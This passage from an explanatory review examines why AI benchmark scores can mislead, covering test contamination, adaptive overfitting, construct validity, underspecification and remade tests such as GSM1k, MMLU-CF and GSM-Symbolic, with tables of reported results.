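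The models in the two studies may also have learned different things. Bordt and colleagues tested a model so contaminated that it got over 97% of the leaked questions right. On questions that had not leaked, it scored 42.2%, compared with 41.9% for a clean model, so it had evidently memorised individual answers. The gains on MuSR, by contrast, carried over to unseen mysteries. A general method might last longer than a memorised answer, especially if the model keeps using it, but neither study tested this.

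The forgetting experiments could hardly have detected such an effect. The researchers removed near-duplicates from their benchmarks so that training on one question would not help with another. They also used only exact copies of questions, because they expected their small models to gain little from reworded ones and so understate the effect in larger models. They cite earlier work in which training on rephrased questions raised the score of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by more than 20 points.

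*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* offers some contrary evidence about pretraining data, concluding that even a single occurrence of a test item there matters. Training length may explain part of the disagreement. The study's largest model, a 65-billion-parameter Llama, trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, only slightly more than the Chinchilla-optimal amount for its size. Bordt and colleagues would also expect a single copy to have some effect at that length. The study also relied on the usual comparison with a clean subset, and the leaked questions may have been easier than the clean ones.

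### Remaking ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The argument about rankings comes from image recognition. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures in ten. By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade choosing models by their scores on the same test images. This could have favoured models that did better on those particular images than on new ones, even though researchers weren't training on them.

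Recht and colleagues built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They drew new images from the original sources, matching the ImageNet photographs to about the same years as the old ones, and followed the original labelling instructions. Two of the researchers labelled the CIFAR-10 images, as students had done for the original. Models scored 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test, but their order hardly changed.

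| Test and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10: cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

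The old scores predicted the new ones well. On CIFAR-10, the best-fitting line was

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7,

with both accuracies in per cent. A model that scored 90% on the old test would score about 79% on the new one, and a model that scored 95% would score about 88%. The drop is smaller for the better model. On ImageNet the slope was 1.11, so the better models kept slightly more than their full lead there too.

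If developers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the later models should have lost more on new images, not less, because they came after years of tuning on the same test. The researchers instead attributed the drop to slightly harder images, and they could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by choosing only the easiest images from their new collection.

The image models had not trained on the test pictures, so the experiment shows only what happens when researchers repeatedly select models on one test. Contamination of language models is a different problem, in which some models have seen the answers and others have not.

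### Choosing among models on the same test

This kind of repeated selection can lead to adaptive overfitting. Suppose developers fix *k* models in advance and test them all on *n* randomly drawn questions. By chance, each model will score somewhat above or below its true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, states that the chance of an error larger than ε is at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²) for any one model. For *k* models, the chance that at least one has so large an error is therefore at most *k* times that. Setting this total equal to δ and solving for ε gives

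ε = √(ln(2*k*/δ) / (2*n*)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all *k* scores are within ε of the true accuracies.

For 1,000 models, 500 questions and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 10 points, so the best model could owe several points of its score to luck. But the bound depends on the number of models only through a logarithm, so a million models would raise it only to about 13 points. The number of questions has a much larger effect. With 10,000 questions, the bound for 1,000 models is about 2 points.

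The guarantee fails once developers use earlier scores to design new models. Suppose a developer submits 1,000 sheets of random answers to a test of 500 yes-or-no questions. About half the sheets will score slightly above 50% and the rest slightly below. The developer reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then answers each question by a majority vote of all 1,000 sheets. This reconstructs much of the answer key from the scores alone, so the new sheet would score about 87% on the test, but the same procedure would score 50% on new questions.

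Real developers rarely do anything like this. They usually try changes they expect to help on any test, and most of their new models are variations on old ones. Different image classifiers also make the same mistakes far more often than their accuracy alone would suggest, so 1,000 similar models don't provide 1,000 independent chances of a lucky score.

Machine learning competitions provide more direct evidence. In contests on the website Kaggle, participants can check their progress on a public ranking many times, but a separate test, used only once, decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the two rankings in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This is good evidence against the common worry that repeated use makes old benchmarks unreliable. Like the remade image tests, though, it doesn't cover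 models that have trained on the answers.

### A deliberately different ImageNet

The remade ImageNet test used the same categories and the same kind of photographs as the original, so perhaps the rankings survived only because the tests were so similar. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) therefore built *ImageNot*, a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could make it. It is the same size, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each, but shares none of ImageNet's categories. Its categories are an arbitrary mixture that includes cleats and batters, whereas ImageNet's include 147 kinds of dog. Software chose the images from a huge web crawl by their captions, and no human checked them, so many of the labels are wrong.

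The researchers trained nine image classifier designs from scratch on ImageNot, ranging from AlexNet in 2012 to recent ones. They gave each design the same budget for tuning and training. Accuracies ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. But the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by about the same proportion. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* adds that ImageNet rankings remain largely the same when the scoring rule changes, for instance when a model may make five guesses instead of one.

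ImageNot suggests that researchers would have made much the same progress in image recognition with a quite different benchmark. This is reassuring for science, but less so for someone about to release a model, because Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every design on the new data, whereas a released model has to handle new inputs without retraining. They also warn against extending their result to benchmarks meant to measure what a model can do.

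Moritz Hardt has made the most developed case for trusting benchmark rankings. In an essay on benchmarks from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", because they worked even though researchers broke the statistical rules for using them. On this view, the useful result of a benchmark is the ranking of the models, not their accuracy scores.

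But Hardt does not think that the rankings of language models are as reliable as those of image classifiers. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), which introduces an interview from October, reports his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. One problem is that language models train on unknown web data, so a worse model may rank higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Another is that leaderboards now combine many different tasks into one ranking, which can make the order depend on models that should be irrelevant.

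An invented example shows how this can happen. Model A beats model B on two tasks, and B beats A on a third. On a leaderboard ordered by average rank, A comes first. Two weaker models then join, which lose to B on every task and to A on the first two, but beat A on the third. A drops from second to fourth on the third task, and B takes the lead overall, although neither A nor B has changed.

### Uneven preparation in language models

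In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) study "training on the test task", by which they mean any use of knowledge about a test during training that doesn't involve its actual questions. For example, a developer might add other multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data, or choose the mixture of training text that gives the best benchmark scores. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and distinguish it from contamination.

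*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a direct form of this preparation, called benchmark-targeted ranking. An embedding model scores a sample of web documents by their closeness to benchmark examples, and a second program learns to predict these scores so that developers can rank billions of documents and keep the best matches. Spiesberger and colleagues began their search for semantic duplicates in much the same way, so selecting data by similarity to a benchmark is likely to bring in reworded test questions as well, unless the developer removes them.

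Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, about when developers began to report practices of this kind, and estimated how much better the newer models did than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. They then finetuned every model on the same practice material and tested it again. The material for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was about 600,000 worked problems.

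| Test | Difference between newer and older models | Difference after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC, model scores each answer separately | 0.1 points | – |
| ARC, multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, model scores each answer separately | 1.2 points | – |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

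The newer models' lead on MMLU and GSM8K disappeared once researchers had also trained the older models for this kind of test. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead in the usual format, where the evaluator checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. They led by more than 11 points when the researchers listed the same answers as options A to D. When the researchers switched MMLU from lettered options to the continuation format, the newer models lost most of their lead.

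Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because a model that had memorised the answers should have had some advantage in both formats. Newer models seem to have mainly become better at answering multiple-choice questions. This was enough to change the apparent ranking of whole families of models. Qwen 1.5 looked much better than Llama 2, and the older Pythia models did no better than guessing, but with equal practice all three performed similarly for the same amount of computation.

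This research weakens the case against contamination in one respect, since it attributes a large rise in scores to practice with the format of a test. But it also weakens the claim that published rankings are reliable. Like shallow generalisation from semantic duplicates, such practice raises a model's score on fresh questions too, so its effect does not show up in the overfitting gap.

Some of the preparation is useful to users, since practice at mathematics problems can make a model better at mathematics. The study found that Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which is far more expensive to run. Heavy finetuning also didn't make the models all alike, although teaching them the same material could have hidden real differences. Those trained with more computation still scored higher, and the relationship between computation and score became more regular after finetuning.

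Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every language model the same practice before comparing them. They draw an analogy with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, held at an altitude of 2,340 metres, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not forbid such training afterwards, and other athletes took it up. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to give models this practice without a separate set of practice data. Models ranked quite differently on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, before this adjustment, but the two rankings agreed much better afterwards. The method did not change the rankings on GSM8K and a variant of it, which already agreed.

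Equal practice corrects for differences in how familiar models are with a type of task, but not for test answers that one model has memorised and another hasn't. Leaks can be uneven, as they were among the four base models that Qin and colleagues compared. ERNIE's true rank among them is uncertain, but contamination on that scale could clearly change the order. Rankings of image models stayed stable, but none of those models had trained on the test images, so their stability isn't evidence against this.

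### When the order is not enough

A reliable ranking is enough for a developer to choose between two models for the same job, or to check that a new version is better than the last. But the decision to release a model for a particular use often also depends on how many errors it will make, so the developer needs to know its actual accuracy, not just its rank.

Suppose a developer will release an image classifier only if it is at least 75% accurate, and the best candidate scores 80% on the original ImageNet test. According to the line Recht and colleagues fitted, it would score about 69% on the remade test. The developer would be right to choose that candidate over the others, but wrong to release it. The developer could use the fitted line to correct the score, but the researchers had to collect new images and test dozens of models on them to fit that line.

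Accuracy can fall much further when the inputs change more. Salaudeen and Hardt cite ObjectNet, a test that shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Standard ImageNet models lost 40 to 45 points on it. A model that was 80% accurate on ImageNet would misidentify most of the objects in ObjectNet, even if it was still the best model available and had never seen a test image in training.

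## The case that benchmarks fail mainly by measuring the wrong thing

Some researchers think most benchmark failures are like the one on ObjectNet, where contamination played no part. If they are right, a developer who removed every leaked question would still overestimate the model, because the test measures a narrower ability than people assume.

### From a score to a claim about ability

Construct validity is easiest to judge when a benchmark has a narrow purpose. If a speech recognition test uses recorded phone calls, anyone can check whether they resemble the calls the system will have to transcribe. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that this kind of check fails for benchmarks that researchers treat as measures of general ability. Their examples are ImageNet and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a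 collection of language tasks. A test of general ability should draw its tasks from a theory of vision or language, but the designers of these benchmarks mostly used what was easy to obtain. Raji and colleagues compare the result to a museum in a children's book that claims to show everything in the world but contains only some of it.

This argument doesn't show how wrong a score will be. Model rankings on ImageNet carried over to quite different images, so a benchmark can help researchers find better models even if it falls well short of testing general vision. Raji and colleagues accept that such benchmarks are useful but object to the broad claims people base on them.

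*The Benchmarking Epistemology* sets out what else must be true before a score supports a broader claim. If M(F) stands for the measured performance of a set of models F, A for the additional assumptions and I for the conclusion, the inference has the form

M(F) ∧ A → I,

where ∧ means "and". Stronger conclusions need more assumptions, which fall into several kinds of validity. Four of them matter here.

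| Validity | What must be true | What the score then supports |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The test items are independent of the model, come from one distribution and are numerous enough | Performance on more items of the same kind |
| External | Results hold up on related datasets and scoring rules | Performance on other relevant benchmarks |
| Content | The items and the scoring rule represent the task | Performance on the task in general, such as image classification |
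| Consequential | The scoring rule reflects the costs of errors to users, and the task fits the application | Usefulness in that application |

Contamination breaks the independence condition in the first row. A benchmark with perfectly clean data can still fail in the other three.

In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), Liao, Taori and colleagues draw on 107 papers about flawed evaluations in machine learning to distinguish two kinds of validity. They use "learning problem" to mean a dataset and its scoring rule, as distinct from the task these stand for. Internal validity concerns mistakes within one learning problem, including contamination. External validity concerns whether progress on that problem carries over to other learning problems and to the task. They note that researchers knew the internal problems well but kept repeating them, and had only recently begun to study external validity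 in depth.

WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasts, is a clean test but still a poor basis for choosing a model. Its test data change every year, so it is hard for developers to fit models to them. GraphCast, a machine learning model, beat a leading physics-based system on several WeatherBench measures. But according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, such models often produce blurred forecasts at longer range, which hedges against uncertainty.

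Scoring forecasts by squared error encourages models to predict an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, bringing winds of 100 km/h to the town it hits and 20 km/h to the other. A forecast that picks one town is exactly right half the time and 80 km/h out for both towns the other half, so its average squared error is 3,200. A forecast of 60 km/h for both towns is always 40 km/h out, which gives an average squared error of only 1,600, although it warns nobody of a storm. This is a grading gap between score and usefulness, like the one that appears when maintainers of a software project reject code that passed a benchmark's tests.

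### Equal scores, different models

Even a test that represents the task well may not distinguish a reliable model from an unreliable one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models with about the same score on a held-out test. The model a developer gets then depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that determines the starting values of the model's parameters, among other things.

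They illustrate the problem with a standard model of epidemics. Let *N* be the population, *S* the number of people still susceptible, *I* the number infected, β the transmission rate and *D* the average number of days for which a person is infectious. The number infected changes at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = β(*I*/*N*)*S* − *I*/*D*.

Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so *S* ≈ *N* and the rate is about (β − 1/*D*)*I*. Infections therefore grow exponentially, and early case counts can determine only the difference β − 1/*D*. Suppose, with invented values, that one forecaster uses β = 0.3 and *D* = 10, and another uses β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. The difference is 0.2 in both cases, so both forecasts fit the early data equally well. But the first forecaster predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 4.5%. To choose between the forecasts, they need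 other evidence, such as how long patients remain infectious.

D'Amour and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers. They trained ResNet-50, a common design, on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They tested each model on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-C, a set of the ordinary test pictures with defects added. They did the same with 30 versions of BiT, a larger classifier trained on far more images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation (a measure of how much the versions differed) in brackets.

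| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet-C: brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| ImageNet-C: pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet-C: motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet-C: contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

A ResNet-50 model one standard deviation above the average would get 22% of pixelated pictures right, compared with 17% for a model one standard deviation below, even if their ordinary scores were identical. The ordinary scores did not help identify the better models, because their correlation with the ImageNet-C scores was too weak to distinguish from zero.

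But underspecification explains only a small part of the loss. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50 model's score by 56 points, whereas changing the seed typically changed it by two or three. On ObjectNet, the most natural of these tests, all 50 models did about equally badly. Most of the drop on shifted data was common to every version, so a developer could have measured it with any one of them. Underspecification matters more when average performance is acceptable but some versions fall below the required standard. For instance, when D'Amour and colleagues tested ten versions of an eye-disease classifier, the versions differed more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test.

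### Shortcut learning

A model can also score well by relying on a clue that happens to accompany the right answer, which researchers call shortcut learning. D'Amour and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Winkler and others that a skin cancer classifier relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the skin around lesions they judged cancerous, and the marks appeared in the photographs. Held-out photographs from the same source would also contain such marks, so the classifier could do well on them without having seen them before. In use, it would have to judge lesions that no doctor had marked yet.

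In this case, the best possible score required the shortcut, because the doctors may have used information that wasn't visible in the picture. In other cases, a model can score equally well with or without a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90, but some relied much more than others on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A search for leaked test items would not have found either problem.

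### The same problems in obscure programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested whether programming ability carries over to languages that models have rarely seen. Five models had to solve 80 short problems in five esoteric languages, which people mostly invent as jokes or puzzles. The problems range from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and in Whitespace only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. GitHub has about 685,000 projects tagged as Python, but only 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck and 125 as Whitespace.

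The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, the highest score was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting in Befunge-98, whose programs run across a two-dimensional grid. Every model had the full documentation, and GPT-5.4 had up to five attempts at each problem, with feedback after every failure. The best score in Brainfuck was 6.2%, and no model solved any problems in Whitespace. Adding three worked examples to the instructions raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

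In an earlier abstract of *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra wrote that results on standard coding tests "increasingly reflect memorization rather than genuine reasoning". But a good human programmer would probably also struggle in Brainfuck with only a manual and five attempts, so models' low scores on the benchmark may reflect unfamiliar and deliberately awkward languages rather than a lack of reasoning. The later abstract instead describes the benchmark as a test of performance on unfamiliar languages.

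Newer results largely support this objection, at least for the strongest models. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six models the same problems in four of the languages, but let them work as agents that could edit files, run their programs any number of times and submit up to three solutions to each problem. The table compares the results with published scores on SWE-bench Verified, which uses Python.

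| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Four esoteric languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |

GPT-5.4, which had scored at most 11.2% in any of these languages, now solved 319 of 320 problems. It and Opus 4.6 often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code, and debugged the Python rather than the Brainfuck. When the researchers banned this method, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 Brainfuck problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. Both could evidently work out the solutions, but had trouble keeping track of long, cryptic programs.

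Weaker models gained almost nothing from written advice to use the same method. With a library of ready-made Python helpers, Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to solving 64, but Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7.

The original experiment thus had its own construct validity problem, since it greatly underestimated what GPT-5.4 could do with better tools. Even so, the comparison with SWE-bench Verified supports the wider argument, because the six agents score within 7 points of each other there but up to 88 points apart in the esoteric languages. A company with its own programming language, absent from public code, would learn little from the SWE-bench scores about which agent could handle it.

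### Waymo's cars in a freeway closure

Waymo's driverless taxis are an example with no benchmark questions to leak. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation, reached a similar conclusion from about 50 million driverless miles.

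On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Three had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also describes a video of a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every city.

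Waymo's safety record comes from real traffic, but it is weak evidence about this kind of failure. The comparison uses crash rates for human drivers on ordinary streets and leaves out freeways. It also counts injury crashes, so a car that enters a closed lane and hits nobody doesn't affect the figure. Waymo's numbers imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers, and three more would still leave the reduction at 82% after rounding.

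This is weaker evidence of false confidence in a score. Waymo uses a separate safety review, not these crash figures, to decide whether its cars are ready. It also knew about the problem, because similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective steps.

### How leaks can hide a shift gap

Those who blame benchmark failures mainly on poor validity must still take contamination seriously, because every stronger claim in the table of validity conditions depends on a sound measurement in the first row. Liao and colleagues cite CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, where 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training data. When researchers removed the duplicates, accuracy fell by as much as 14% of its previous value.

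Contamination also makes a shift gap harder to measure. The problems in EsoLang-Bench include standard exercises like those in MBPP, and Spiesberger and colleagues found near-copies of every MBPP problem in Olmo 3's training data. A perfect score in Python may therefore be partly due to solutions in the model's training data. If so, the 89-point drop from that score to the best score in an esoteric language combines the effects of contamination and unfamiliar languages.

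D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for each behaviour that matters in use, but these can leak too. Suppose a developer tests a model on 400 ordinary questions and 100 unusual ones. The model gets 80% of the ordinary questions and 30% of the unusual ones right, for a total of 70%, and the developer can see that it is weak on unusual questions. If the unusual questions had leaked and the model got 90% of them right, the total would be 82%, and the model would seem better at unusual questions than ordinary ones. It would still get only 30% of users' new unusual questions right. The weakness would come from distribution shift, but the developer would miss it because of contamination.

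## Whether scores fall on new or reworded questions

Researchers can look for contamination without seeing a model's training data. They write new questions of the same kind as the public ones and compare the model's scores on the two sets. The difference estimates how much the model has overfitted to the public questions.

The estimate depends on how well the two sets match. If the new questions are harder, as they probably were on the remade ImageNet test, every model's score falls, including those of models that never saw the old ones. A fair remake copies the old test's sources, instructions and format, and then checks that the difficulty came out the same. Researchers can do this by giving both tests to people, or to a model too old to have seen either. The old model's drop then measures the difference in difficulty, and subtracting it from a suspect model's drop leaves an estimate of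 the inflation:

inflation ≈ (suspect's old score − suspect's new score) − (clean model's old score − clean model's new score).

Suppose a model suspected of contamination falls from 80% to 70% and a clean one falls from 60% to 56%. If harder questions affect both models equally, they explain 4 of the suspect model's 10 lost points but not the other 6.

### A second set of school mathematics problems

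GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, contains word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The data company Scale AI paid people to write a close imitation, called GSM1k, without help from language models (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*).

Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and then wrote a new one that took a set number of steps, so that the new test had about the same mixture of short and long problems. A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this and other checks. The researchers then dropped another 170 to make the answers about as large as those in GSM8K, because large numbers are harder for language models.

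People could hardly tell GSM1k problems from GSM8K problems. When 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five, they were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another 14 people, given 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could, solved an average of 4.4 from GSM1k and 4.1 from GSM8K. GSM1k is therefore about as hard as GSM8K, and perhaps slightly easier.

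The check with uncontaminated models is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8K, and found little difference between scores on the old and new problems. But the largest GPT-2 model solved 0.9% of the old problems and 0.7% of the new ones, which is too few to tell which set is harder.

The researchers tested dozens of models between April and July 2024. These are some of the results:

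| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | −4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | +3.8 |

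With tests of this size, chance alone can move the difference in scores by about four points either way for a model that gets half the questions right, and by about two for a model that gets 90% right. The biggest drops are too large to be due to chance alone. Almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models also did worse on the new test, which is more convincing than any single result.

Individual figures still depend on how the researchers asked the questions. Their standard instructions began with five solved problems from GSM8K's practice set. When they used examples from elsewhere and a slightly different answer format, the drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, and the drop for Phi-3 Medium disappeared. The drop for one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 points to 3.5. The two largest drops in the table remained, at 5.8 points for Yi and 7.4 for Math-Shepherd.

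GSM1k therefore gives only limited support to the argument about false security. Some small models had inflated scores, but even Yi kept more than four-fifths of its score on problems it could not have seen. GPT-4o did as well on new school mathematics problems as on the public ones.

### How much memorisation explains

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models with the largest drops had memorised GSM8K. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and it usually finds text from its training data more predictable. For each model, they averaged this quantity over the GSM8K test set:

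(1/*c*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

where *x*ᵢ is the *i*th token of a problem and *c* is the number of characters in it. A higher value means that the model finds the problem more predictable.

Models that were better at predicting the text of GSM8K tended to have larger score drops on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models identically. Some models did not fit this pattern. Of all the models, the basic version of Mixtral-8x22B was the worst at predicting the text and the version trained to follow instructions was the best, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. The Llemma models predicted the text very well, but their scores barely dropped. Their developers had published the training data and reported very few GSM8K problems in it.

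Math-Shepherd had the second-largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k, even though it didn't assign the GSM8K test set an especially high probability. Its training used a second model that graded each step of a solution. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this grader passed on information about the correct reasoning for GSM8K problems, even if the problems never appeared in the training text. They add that developers may have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or picked the final version of a model by its benchmark score. The drop would include the effects of any of these practices, so it shouldn't all be attributed to leaked questions.

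The leading models may have held up because their developers filtered the data better, or because the models could solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just that one.

This explanation also fits the fact that leaked questions can raise a score only by turning wrong answers into right ones. If a model can already solve 93% of a test, contamination can add at most 7 points, but if it can solve only 40%, contamination could add up to 60. GSM1k therefore provides little reassurance about the harder benchmarks that developers now use to compare their best models.

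Comparing a model's scores on the original and new questions also can't detect practice that helps with both, such as the practice behind newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K in the comparison by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. A stable score shows the model can solve new problems of this type, which is useful to people who have such problems, but it doesn't show how well the model handles other kinds of mathematics.

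### Harder questions in MMLU-CF

*MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger fall. GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU but 73.4% on the replacement that Zhao and colleagues built. They present the low score as a sign that their test is free of contamination.

But Zhao and colleagues had also made their benchmark harder on purpose. They collected 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from public websites, cleaned the set, and had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of the remaining questions on a scale from 0 to 9. Nearly a third of the original MMLU questions had ratings below 4, whereas they chose questions with ratings centred on 6. They then made three changes to the questions and tested GPT-4o after each one.

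| Test | GPT-4o's score | Points lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Original MMLU | 88.0% | – |
| New questions, unchanged | 79.8% | 8.2 |
| Reworded | 78.6% | 1.2 |
| Options also shuffled | 77.9% | 0.7 |
| One option sometimes replaced by "None of the other choices" | 73.4% | 4.5 |

The last change makes many questions harder even for someone who knows the subject, because when the right answer is missing, they must rule out every remaining option. The drop at the first step reflects both harder questions and any benefit GPT-4o had from seeing the original test, and the figures can't separate the two. Rewording and shuffling, which shouldn't change the difficulty much, account for only 1.9 points. The gap due to overfitting is therefore probably much smaller than 14.6 points.

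Zhao and colleagues also applied the same changes to the original MMLU, and GPT-4o's score fell more there than on the new questions. This difference is a better sign of contamination than the total fall, because it compares the effect of the same changes on a famous test and on less familiar questions.

MMLU-CF may also miss some contamination. Its questions came from public web pages, so a model may have trained on the originals. Rewording the questions protects only against models that memorised the exact text. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on one wording of a problem can help a model with another wording.

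The design includes a good way to detect future leaks. Zhao and colleagues split the 20,000 questions into two matched halves, then published one and kept the other secret. Before publication, nearly all the models scored within one point of each other on the two halves. If a later model does much better on the public half, a difference in difficulty between the halves can't be the reason.

### New numbers and irrelevant details

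Another way to test for memorisation is to keep a problem's structure but change its answer. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. A model that had only memorised the original answers would get the new versions wrong.

A further test added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, since the smaller kiwis still count, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted five.

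| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

The drops in the middle column suggest that some small models had memorised parts of GSM8K, but the evidence is statistically weak. A model that can solve 85% of such problems could easily score anywhere from 78% to 92% on a given set of 100, so even Gemma's 8-point drop is hard to distinguish from chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the assumptions their critics prefer. They also point out that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions. But all the models took the same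 100 problems, so their results aren't independent.

Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 6 points on GSM1k but none on this test, although both are based on GSM8K. Such differences are a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from one model's drop on one remade test.

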